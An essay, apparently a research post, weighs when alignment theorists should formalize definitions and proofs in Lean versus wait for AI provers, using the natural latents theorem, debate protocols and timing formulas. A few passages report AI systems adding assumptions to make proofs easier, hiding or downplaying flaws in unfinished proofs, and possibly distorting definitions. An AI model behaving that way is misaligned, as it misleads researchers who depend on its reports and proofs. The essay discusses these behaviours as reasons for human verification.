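When Lorell announced the result, a commenter worried that the AI might have proved something other than the intended theorem. Lorell had read the main statement and the definitions behind it and thought they were right. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also checked the files for tricks and found none. Another commenter still had some doubts, because a model that reads AI-written text may pick up the habits of the model that wrote it.

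The best answer came from someone who had formalized the conjecture by hand before the announcement. Lorell's files, plus a little code to bridge the two versions, gave a proof of this person's own statement, and they then ran the result through Comparator. They had seen AI systems add assumptions to make a proof easier, and they pointed out that they no longer had to trust any AI output.

This avoids the problem with proving two theorems equivalent. The check requires only that the kernel accept a proof of the statement that a person had written and understood, and it did. The result doesn't depend on how closely Lorell's statement resembled the handwritten one, or on whether the bridge used it naturally.

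This case is good evidence for writing statements by hand and leaving the proofs to machines. The handwritten part needs only a few definitions and one theorem, and it was just as useful after the machine proof arrived. The evidence for writing the statement early is weaker. The same person could have written it the day after the announcement and run the same check, provided they had not looked at Lorell's version first. The advantages of having it ready were that nobody could suspect it was copied from the AI's reading of the problem, and that any prover could have used it as a target in the meantime.

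A later extension shows what can happen without such a target. A contributor working mainly with GPT-5.6 proved a version for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. They had looked over the definitions and statements and were happy with them, but later noticed that the proof gave a bound for weak natural latents, when they had meant strong ones. A strong latent can be recovered from any single observable, while recovering a weak one takes all the observables but one.

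The weak and strong definitions can differ greatly. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent coin tosses, and let X₃ record whether they match. Any two of the three determine the third, so the pair (X₁, X₂) is a perfect weak latent. But each observable alone leaves one bit of the pair unknown, so the pair is far from being a strong latent. With only two observables, "all but one" means "one" and the definitions coincide, so the original theorem didn't show that a choice between them would be needed.

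The contributor soon had formal proofs for strong latents, weak latents and the cases in between. The mistake did little harm because the person who knew what the theorem was supposed to mean was still working on it. If someone had formalized the extension years later from a forum post, they could easily have mistaken the weak version for the intended one.

### A proof that explains little

Lorell did not write the first proof out in prose, joking that it was unfit for human company, and did not try to explain where 1771 came from. A commenter asked why such a simple problem had been so hard, and whether the field might be missing a concept that would make the proof short or the conjecture might be an unnatural one. Lorell did not know, and had not gone through the details of the proof carefully. Lorell saw not having to do so as both a drawback and an advantage of formalizing it in Lean.

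The incorrect 2025 proof had seemed more informative than the Lean proof. It described what the best latents look like and how to make them deterministic by merging values. The Lean proof shows that a good deterministic latent exists, but not how to find it. Lorell still wants a simpler proof, ideally one that constructs the latent.

This is partly why people kept working on the constant. Lorell argued that if the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on steps that have little to do with why the theorem is true, while a proof of a nearly exact bound would have to follow the structure of the problem more closely. The person who had given up on their own attempt promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant.

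The ugly proof is enough for researchers who only want to use the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell had been stuck on this question for months in 2025, and they could safely build on the result once the Lean proof existed. In hindsight, they would have lost little by leaving the proof to machines and working on something else, though nobody could have known in April 2025 that the wait would be only 16 months.

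The case was also unusually favorable. The new concept reduces to entropies, which are standard, and the theorem's statement fits on half a page. Extensive numerical searches had suggested that the theorem was true, so the provers were probably not working on a false claim. Debate and infra-Bayesianism have none of these advantages.

It is unclear how much the theorem matters. Wentworth and Lorell called it foundational when they first thought they had proved it. Someone who later used a great many tokens working on the constant doubted that the problem was particularly important to the wider research program. They kept at it because it was a fun challenge and had taken little of their own time.

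## Whether alignment theory is settled enough to formalize

Natural latents were ready to formalize because Wentworth and Lorell had already settled on the definitions and knew which theorem they wanted. Elsewhere in alignment theory, the definitions are still changing. Some researchers see this as a reason to keep the theory in prose for now, while others see it as a reason to start formalizing, since a proof assistant forces people to say exactly what they mean.

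### A forecast from January 2025

The undergraduate who tried to start a shared library of definitions first argued for one in *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a post from January 2025. The student expected AI systems to write near-superhuman proofs in Lean within two or three months, because AlphaProof had already reached olympiad silver-medal level, OpenAI's o3 had just made a big jump on a benchmark of hard mathematics, and a proof checker's verdict is an ideal training reward. The student thought that for a while these systems would solve hard problems on demand but plan long projects poorly, so the scarce skill would be asking the right questions.

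The student therefore wanted theorists to agree on formal definitions immediately and prepare 100 to 1,000 questions each, without spending time on the proofs of known theorems. The student also wanted them to insist on formal proofs from AI systems, because most models hid or played down the flaws in proofs they could not complete.

The forecast was about eight to sixteen months too early, depending on which later result counts as near-superhuman. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released at the end of April, solved only a small fraction of PutnamBench. In July, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), this persuaded mathematicians who had dismissed AI to try it, and they found that it could help with new research. AxiomProver finished all 12 Putnam problems in December, and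 the proofs of the natural latents theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem followed in August 2026.

Theorists who had followed the advice would have had to keep their files working as Lean and Mathlib changed during that time. But they would have had their definitions ready, and they would have saved the week or two that the student estimated unprepared researchers would spend thinking of questions. Saving two weeks matters a great deal if the useful period lasts three months, but much less if it lasts several years, which one reader of the post thought quite possible.

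The student also expected provers to arrive well before systems that could manage a long project, but the two arrived almost together. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem planned most of the work and wrote the supporting theory themselves, so there was hardly a period when machines could prove theorems but needed people to prepare everything else. The advice to leave known proofs alone has held up better, because known proofs are now the easiest part to hand over to machines.

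### Question banks

Nobody built the question bank, because Lean lacked the objects the questions were about. In another post, lunatic at large announced a "last call for formalizing question statements" and complained that Mathlib contained almost no game theory. Even if a perfect reasoner had appeared the next day, the student could not have checked its proofs on any of their current research questions.

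Others have since started to fill such gaps. Lean's list of milestones for June 2026 includes EconLib, Axiom Math's library of economic theory, and StatLib, a library for mathematical statistics. *Updates* (GasStationManager, 2026) describes a Lean library on the theory of machine learning, with a proof that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, converges under suitable conditions. Alignment theorists who waited got these libraries without having to build them, although nobody designed the libraries for them.

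Good questions take a lot of work to write, even in established fields. The research group Epoch AI collects unsolved mathematical problems for AI systems, with programs that check the answers, and its *FrontierMath* describes the problems as labor-intensive to create. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* lists 50 as of the end of July 2026. Epoch AI had just dropped two others because the checking programs could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. If a question is stated in Lean, the kernel checks the proof, but someone still has to make sure the statement is faithful to the question. A researcher's own questions can be easier and less important than Epoch AI's, and many would share definitions, but 100 per person is still a lot.

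Some alignment questions, such as "How small can the constant in the natural latents theorem be?", could go into a problem bank today, but many aren't ready. Before "Is a quantilizer safe over many decisions?" could go in, someone would have to decide whether harms add up and whether earlier actions affect later options. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published a list of research questions for alignment, including which large-scale variables describe how a neural network changes during training. A prover can't start on that question because its answer would be the definitions needed to state it formally.

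### Whether proofs are the bottleneck

By 2026, a more careful form of the argument was that AI was improving at mathematics faster than at AI research, so for a time people would be able to verify AI systems faster than the systems advanced. The limit would be how quickly people could write specifications, which are precise statements of what to prove. Hardly anyone was building the tools to turn, say, $100 million of computing into theorems useful for safety.

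In the spring of 2026, the period between near-superhuman AI mathematics and a superhuman AI researcher looked fairly long. Supporters of the argument expected the first by early 2027, while forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave December 2028 as their median date for the second. In November the same group said that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. If so, the period may be short.

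Critics doubted that there was much to specify. Economists and physicists know of very few precise mathematical problems whose solutions would excite them, because turning a question into mathematics is usually most of the work, and alignment may have almost no such problems. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* contains an older version of this objection. Suppose an AI can only output formal proofs of theorems people give it, and a simple program reports whether each proof is valid and then deletes it. Such an AI might be safe to run, but how to use it to prevent a catastrophe is an open problem.

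Supporters replied that making proofs easy to produce also helps people find the right concepts, because they can quickly see what a definition implies. A game theorist could change an assumption and learn the new equilibria almost at once. They accepted that some questions are still too far from mathematics to formalize, such as whether an AI's values would reliably converge on good ones. They thought others were closer, such as how to break a neural network down into circuits.

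The natural latents work gives some support to both sides. Claude Opus 5's counterexample to the stronger version of the theorem is an example of the quick testing that supporters have in mind. But the main theorem may not matter much to the wider research program, even though it was stated exactly and carried a cash prize. Proving many theorems won't help much if most of the problems people can state matter little to that program.

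### Resolution

Resolution, the largest effort to automate alignment theory, does not depend on Lean. Researchers from UK AISI and Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn, founded the nonprofit in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who formalized the debate theorem in 2023, leads its research. According to Resolution's funding announcement, Coefficient Giving has granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

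Resolution plans to have AI models do informal mathematics and run experiments, while people with good research taste decide what is worth pursuing. Its launch post suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models are still worse than the best researchers at such judgments. Resolution values proofs highly and considers "even a pseudo-proof" worth hundreds of experiments.

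This makes sense if the theories are only simplified models of real AI systems, as Resolution expects its own to be. A formal proof would then remove one source of doubt but leave a bigger one, which is whether the theorem applies to the real system. Experiments can help answer that question.

Models may produce convincing but faulty informal proofs. Resolution proposes that models from different companies check one another, in the hope that theory and experiments will each catch errors the other misses. But researchers can dismiss experimental evidence, as they did when they explained away the numerical counterexamples to the failed natural latents proof of 2025. A failed Lean proof would have been harder to dismiss. Resolution also treats it as uncertain whether automation will work in time, and predicts that some mistakes of taste will be very hard to catch.

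Working informally keeps the definitions free to change, and a system like Theo can formalize the results that turn out to matter. A shared file of exact definitions and statements would be a cheap addition. The Manifund applicant's minimum request of $7,000 is less than 0.005% of Resolution's grant, which includes a small budget for outside research and shared infrastructure.

### Four versions of debate

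Debate theory has changed quickly, and its history shows which formal work would have lasted. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) compares the earlier protocols with its own new one.

| Year | Debaters' computing power | Guarantee | Problems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Unlimited | Optimal play leads to the right answer | PSPACE: everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory |
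| 2023 | Limited | One honest strategy wins whatever the opponent does | A much narrower class |
| 2025 | Limited | Every dishonest strategy has some reply that beats it, on average over many questions | Problems that break down into parts in a stable way |
| 2026 | Limited | One honest strategy wins whatever the opponent does, on every question | The same as in 2025 |

In the 2026 protocol, Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob either wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of the smaller claims for the next round. Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and she says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding an error. The protocol does not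 let Alice rely on a majority of only 50 papers, because a single error could overturn it and Bob might have to check all 50 to find that error.

If Bob has at least a one in four chance in each of three rounds, he catches a false claim in at least one of every 64 debates on average. Checking everything would mean examining 99³, or 970,299, small claims.

In Lean, the change of guarantee between 2025 and 2026 would be a small edit. It would replace "for every Alice there is a Bob" with "there is one Bob that works for every Alice", written `∃ bob, ∀ alice`, and remove the averaging over questions. The protocol would also be quick to replace, since the one in Irving's code takes only about 20 lines, but the proof would have to be completely new. A theorist who had written only definitions and statements would therefore have lost little each time the theory changed, while one who had also written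 the proofs by hand would have lost most of the work.

All of these protocols treat human judgment as a black box that answers questions. Irving's code has a general type for computations that consult several black boxes, and later protocols could have used this type too. He used it to count each player's questions separately, and thought later results would probably also use it to represent machine heuristics that people lack.

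Even the assumption that the judge is a black box may not last. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs on the same breakdown of a problem without knowing more about how the judge works. They conclude that theorists will have to relax this assumption to make further progress. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) goes further and argues that the theory of oversight should center on learning instead of complexity classes such as PSPACE.

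Waiting has also produced a better definition. The stability condition from 2025 turned out to be equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists had already studied. Someone who formalizes debate now can use that concept and the existing theorems about it.

### An agent that came too early

Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, describe an attempt to build a provably safe agent that could rewrite itself. They worked in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can inspect, build, program and destroy one another. An untrusted program suggests each action and supplies a proof that the action is no worse than a default, and a simple verifier checks the proof.

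Before creating a successor with the same design, the agent has to show that the successor will be safe. It knows that the successor will act only after proving an action safe, but it also needs to know that what the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory can't prove this about itself in general. One workaround is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory than its creator's. An agent using theory 100 can then trust a successor using theory 99, which can trust one using theory 98, but the chain ends after a finite number of successors.

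The Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $36,750 for the project, which was meant to test pen-and-paper ideas by implementing them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, also hoped that writing the ideas in code would help vet them. Most of the difficulties were with the tools. For example, the proofs had to contain an internal copy of Botworld, and the software for handling such proofs slowed disproportionately as the number of definitions grew. By 2017 the project had a formal version of Botworld and part of a correctness proof. The estimate for a finished agent was four person-years, on top of more than 25 for the software it relied on.

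Kumar and Fallenstein thought that proofs about AI were mostly premature because the specifications were still unclear, but they considered self-trust an exception. Some reviewers of the earlier work disagreed because they expected real AI systems to rely on heuristics instead of proving theorems. Soares replied that a heuristic won't work well if it approximates a method that fails. MIRI never meant to build practical systems that prove theorems, but the reviewers were right about the systems that companies later built. Spending four person-years on proofs about AI systems that prove theorems would have been a poor use of time, especially since machines can now do much of that work.

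### What people learn by formalizing

The case for starting early is stronger where exact definitions expose a gap in the theory. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* is an example from alignment theory. The researchers wanted a logic for describing an agent's hypotheses in Kosoy's theory. The most ambitious version was a higher-order logic, which can make statements about properties as well as objects. When they tried to define what its sentences mean, the definitions they considered failed. A first-order version for finite sets does work and is enough for many applications. The researchers found the gap by writing carefully on paper, without a proof assistant, though Lean would have exposed it too.

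In 2020, Peter Scholze challenged Lean users to verify a theorem from condensed mathematics, a theory he was developing with Dustin Clausen. De Moura, in *Lean*, quotes Scholze as having spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and still having a "small lingering doubt". The Lean users finished the verification in 2022. Although the theory was new, Scholze's doubt was about the proof rather than what the theorem should say.

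Formalization can turn up gaps in old theories too, though they aren't always important. Aumann's agreement theorem states, roughly, that two people who start with the same probabilities cannot knowingly disagree about how likely an event is once they learn each other's current estimates. Fortune reported that in 2026 Axiom Math's system flagged an assumption Aumann had stated but never proved. In *50 Years of Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson asked what the Lean proof had taught anyone, since people had known for half a century that the theorem requires shared starting probabilities. That may not be the assumption Axiom Math flagged, but finding a gap changes little if every expert can fill it immediately.

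A proof assistant also enforces only a narrow kind of precision. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) defines in Lean what it means for an AI system to have aligned preferences. Lean can check theorems about that definition or a rival one, but it can't settle which definition alignment researchers should adopt.

People learn most of what a formalization can teach them while they are writing it, and they keep what they learned even if they delete the file the next day. A library is valuable only if people go on using its definitions. So while definitions are unsettled, it makes sense to hold off on building a library but still write quick formal drafts. Such a draft might contain a new definition, two or three facts that should follow from it, and one example. The person who proposed the concept should be involved, because they can tell whether a problem lies in the Lean code or in the idea.

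### Signs that a definition has settled

Altair (2025) writes in *Agent foundations* that researchers in the field are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair compares the field to the study of computation, where people found a definition that captured what computers do and could then answer important questions without checking it against the world again. A commenter replied that computation may be an exception, because people have failed to find such neat definitions for many other intuitive ideas.

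Computation also suggests that a definition may be ready to formalize when it matches another that looks very different. Turing machines look nothing like Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, a system for rewriting expressions, yet the two can compute exactly the same functions. This helped convince people that both had captured the same idea. The match between stability and fractional block sensitivity is a smaller example from debate theory. The evidence is weaker for natural latents, whose weak and strong definitions agree for two observables but not for three.

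AI provers can already do much of the work of testing whether a concept in alignment theory is settled. Theorists could give them two competing definitions of the concept and ask for a proof that the definitions are equivalent or a case where they differ. A proof would be some reason to start building on the concept, and a counterexample would show the theorists what they still have to decide.

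## Calculating when to wait

Formalizing a settled definition may take only a fraction of the time with next year's tools, but waiting leaves people without the formal version in the meantime. Researchers in computing and space travel have worked out when to wait for faster tools, but their answer needs changing before it applies to formalization.

### The best time to start

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked in 1999 when someone with a fixed budget should buy a computer for a long calculation. The computing power available at a given price was doubling every 18 months, so a later purchase could finish a big enough job sooner. (According to its first footnote, the paper took two days to write.)

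Suppose a job would take L months with today's tools, and the speed of the tools doubles every d months. After a wait of s months, the tools are 2^(s/d) times as fast and the job takes L·2^(−s/d) months. The finishing time, counted from today, is

F(s) = s + L·2^(−s/d).

Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term and takes something off the second. Waiting pays as long as it takes off more than it adds:

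1. After a wait of s months, the second term is shrinking at a rate of (ln 2/d) · L·2^(−s/d).
2. At the best starting time this rate equals 1, so L·2^(−s/d) = d/ln 2, or about 1.44d.
3. Solving for s gives a wait of (d/ln 2) · ln(L·ln 2/d).

The best time to start is therefore when the job would take about 1.44 doubling times. A job that is already shorter than that should start at once. With d = 18, the threshold is 26 months. Gottbrath and colleagues describe a calculation that would take 41.2 months on a current machine. Someone who waits a year to buy a computer will finish it 3.25 months earlier than someone who starts immediately.

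If a formalization project would take 24 months with today's tools and speed doubles every four months, the threshold is 5.8 months. The best plan is then to wait 8.2 months, work for 5.8 and finish 14 months from now.

| Months of waiting | Months of work | Finishing time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 17.5 |

The exact date matters little, since waiting four months too long delays the finish by only one.

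The four-month doubling time is a guess. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports estimates of 4 and 4.5 months for the doubling time of the length of task AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This doesn't measure how fast AI works. The best wait changes little with d. For the 24-month project, it is 6.1 months if speed doubles every two months and 8.5 months if it doubles every eight. It never exceeds L/e, or 8.8 months here, because very fast progress soon makes the job short and slow progress makes waiting pointless. If the doubling time is more than about 17 months, the project should start today.

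Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied the same reasoning to starships. A civilization may put off leaving for as long as its voyagers expect a later, faster ship to overtake them, which Kennedy called an incentive trap. If speeds grow at a steady rate, the civilization can escape the trap because one departure date gives the earliest arrival. For Barnard's Star, about six light-years away, and speeds that grow by 1.4% a year, Kennedy's earliest arrival was 712 years after 2006, according to Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*. By the formula above, the voyagers would travel for only the last 72 of those years. Heller found much faster growth, 4.72% a year, in speed records from the first steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe. At that rate, no trip that would take less than about 22 years today is worth delaying.

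Kennedy also thought a sudden leap in technology was unlikely to justify waiting. Formalization has already had leaps of that size, such as when Gauss finished the sphere-packing team's proof.

### Switching tools halfway

A Lean project can change tools at any time, unlike a crew halfway to Barnard's Star, which can't change ships, or someone who has spent the whole budget on a computer and can't buy a faster one. People can leave some of the proofs in a file marked `sorry` and continue from there with a newer prover the next month.

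If the team on the 24-month project starts today and always uses the latest tools, by month T it will have done (d/ln 2)·(2^(T/d) − 1) months' worth of work at today's speed. This reaches 24 after 9.5 months. If the team waits eight months and then works the same way, it finishes after 12.1 months. Starting today therefore no longer delays the finish but brings it forward by 2.6 months, although it takes 9.5 months of labor instead of 4.1.

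A rule about finishing dates can't determine whether an earlier result is worth the extra labor. Most formalizations in alignment theory would take far less than 5.8 months, so by the first rule nearly all of them should start today, even if that means a week of tedious work on a proof that a machine could do next spring.

Doubling times are also a poor description of how provers improve. A prover that is too weak for a theorem fails instead of taking longer to prove it. Provers may fail for months before a new model succeeds. For a single piece of work, it is more natural to guess when a machine will be able to do it.

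### A rule in hours

Five numbers are enough for a rough comparison:

- h is the number of hours the work would take by hand now.
- t is the number of months until a machine could do it.
- q is the chance that people will still want the result by then.
- b is the number of hours per month that the result would save its users.
- r is the number of hours people would need to review the machine's version.

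Doing the work now costs h hours. Waiting costs bt hours of lost savings, followed by r hours of review, but only if people still want the result. It is therefore better to do the work now if

q(bt + r) > h.

Here h should include any checking of the handwritten version. The rule assumes the two versions are equally good and omits the price of computing, which is small for a short file.

Suppose that a proof everyone already accepts would take 40 hours to formalize by hand, that machines will be able to formalize it six months from now, and that there is an 80% chance people will still want it then. People can cite the theorem without a formal proof, so assume that having one saves them only half an hour a month. Assume also one hour of review, since the statement is already fixed and the kernel checks the rest. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.8 × (0.5 × 6 + 1) = 3.2 hours, while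 formalizing the proof now takes 40, so the proof should wait. Even on these generous assumptions, doing it by hand would be worthwhile only if machines needed more than eight years to become able to do it.

The length of the machine's proof has little effect on r. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in more than 17 million lines of Lean. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished a series of independent technical checks within a week, too little time for anyone to check the proof by reading it.

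Formalizing a proof by hand now can be worthwhile if people have reason to doubt it. Suppose a group spends 100 hours a month building on a theorem that has a 10% chance of being false. Finding out whether it is false would save an average of 10 hours a month. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting loses the group 0.8 × (10 × 6 + 1) = 48.8 hours, which is more than the 40 hours of work needed now. The failed natural latents proof of 2025 may have been such a case, since the researchers expected to build almost everything else on it.

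Suppose a file with the core definitions of a theory would take 20 hours to write by hand and would save its users five hours a month, because they would stop arguing about what a term covers and could give a prover exact questions. As before, a machine could write it six months from now, but someone who knows the theory might need 12 hours to compare every definition with the intended one. The condition becomes q × (5 × 6 + 12) > 20, so the file is worth writing by hand now if there is more than a 48% chance that people will still want it.

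### Changing the assumptions

Whether to write the definitions by hand now or wait depends heavily on t and r. This table gives the lowest value of q at which writing the file by hand is worthwhile, with h = 20 and b = 5 as before. A dash means no value of q makes it worthwhile.

| Months until a machine can do it | 4 hours of review | 12 hours of review | 24 hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | — | — | 0.69 |
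| 3 | — | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The top row may be the most realistic one for a theory with clear prose definitions. The best models could already turn such definitions into usable Lean by September 2026. If a machine can write the file today, t is zero, and the rule favors writing it by hand only if reviewing the machine's version would take more than 20 hours. That is possible if the definitions are subtle or if the machine had an incentive to distort them to make the proof easier. Otherwise the theorist should spend the time on the prose and let the machine write the Lean.

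For a theory that exists only in forum posts, t is longer, because a machine can't translate a definition that nobody has stated precisely. Much of the 20 hours would go into deciding on a definition, and a better translator wouldn't save those hours.

A longer wait also lowers q, because theorists have more time to change their minds. If they have a one in ten chance of dropping a definition each month, q is 0.73 after three months, 0.53 after six and 0.28 after twelve. In the column for 12 hours of review, q is just too low at three months and just high enough at twelve, so the decision is close whatever t is for a theory that changes this fast.

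The rule undervalues such theories because it doesn't count the time saved by a file that people use for a while and then abandon. At five hours a month, the file has saved the 20 hours spent on it after four months of use, even if someone replaces the whole theory in the fifth.

Enthusiasts are most likely to overestimate b. A file could plausibly save five hours a month for ten theorists who use the same definitions every week, but not for two who talk every day. With q = 0.8, t = 6 and r = 12, the file needs to save at least 2.2 hours a month. The theory of quantilizers is stable but might fail this test, because hardly anyone would use the file.

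### Practice and other uses of the time

The rule counts every hour equally, regardless of who works it or what they learn. But someone who spends 20 hours writing Lean definitions also gets quicker at reading them. If this practice cuts the time they need to review each later file from 12 hours to nine, and they review seven more files, they save 21 hours. That is more than they spent, even if nobody ever uses the first file. Practice at writing proofs is less worthwhile now that machines can do most of that work.

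In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord makes a general argument for learning lasting skills early, since people then have longer to use them. He also gives a strong reason for delay, which is that people see distant problems poorly. He guesses that specific research done now could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it may address the wrong risk, someone else may do it anyway, or later tools may make it easier.

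The rule already accounts for wrong guesses about what matters through q and for better tools through t, so anyone who has estimated both shouldn't also apply Ord's discount. Forty hours of work on the accepted proof save 3.2 hours, or 0.08 hours per hour spent, which happens to be close to Ord's figure. Work on the core definitions saves about 1.7 hours per hour spent if q is 0.8.

That is still a poor use of time for someone with something better to do. Ord thinks early work could be worth ten times as much if it changes a field's direction or brings in more people. A leading debate theorist, for example, might use 20 hours to work out whether the theory should keep treating human judgment as a black box, which would affect everything others do afterward. It would make more sense for a mathematician who wants to learn the theory to write the file, with the theorist answering questions for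 an hour or two.

A formal proof can attract people to a field. Ord accepts that some early research is worthwhile because it gives a field the credibility to attract academics. Lorell's Lean proof attracted several people who lowered its constant, and others could accept the improvements without having to trust the people who made them. The gain may be small, though, since someone who enjoys lowering a constant may not care about the rest of the theory.

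Ord's least certain argument for starting early concerns work that has to happen in stages, like building the floors of a skyscraper. New definitions often develop this way. Someone proposes one, others prove things about it and find that it was slightly wrong, and people have to agree on a replacement. Provers speed up only the proofs. If each round needs a month of discussion, five rounds will take at least five months with any prover, and a group that waits for better provers before writing its first exact definition will still have all five rounds to go.

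### A deadline set by AI progress

When Ord wrote the essay, the median expert in one survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and doing more of the specific research later. That decade is over, and some forecasters now expect the important events within a year or two.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the AI Futures Project's forecast that AI will probably be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only even odds that AI could replace the best researchers before 2029.

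They made the change mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly due to AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much slower growth than such forecasts assume.

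OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. At the late end of the range, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the median expert's date for when most of its panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected too little. Estimates of t should therefore probably lean low.

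A short deadline affects proofs and definitions differently. An AI system that can replace the best researchers can presumably also formalize their theorems, so if such a system arrives in 2027, t is at most about a year. That strengthens the case for leaving proofs to machines. For definitions, the decision depends largely on how valuable theorists' time will be then. Inc. Russia describes a new bottleneck as scientists have to check and interpret more and more results. If the people who understand debate theory have only a few months to review large numbers of machine-written theorems, an hour of their time may be worth far more than it is today.

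The rule can include this by multiplying r by the value of an hour then relative to an hour now. Suppose a machine will be able to write the core definitions two months from now. If an hour of review then is worth the same as an hour now, the definitions are worth writing today only if q is above 0.91. If it is worth three times as much, the condition becomes q × (5 × 2 + 3 × 12) > 20, so any q above 0.43 is enough. The accepted proof should still wait, because its one hour of review, even when tripled, is small compared with 40 hours of work. If events move so fast that nobody has time to use the theory, the review hours are worth nothing, and a two-month head start doesn't justify 20 hours of work on the definitions.

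Nobody knows which of these situations to expect. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. Ord recommends preparing for an early arrival while keeping some projects that take years to produce results. A book, for example, needs about five years to have much effect. Ord sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will come sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

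By the same calculation, the case for building a library by hand over five years is much weaker. Most of that work would become unnecessary once AI gets good at formalization, which is likely to happen long before AI transforms the world.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback in case AI takes longer. A five-year effort to write every proof by hand would not finish in time if AI progresses quickly. If progress is slow, theorists who wait for autoformalization before writing down anything exact would spend those years arguing about terms that a file written in 20 hours could have settled.
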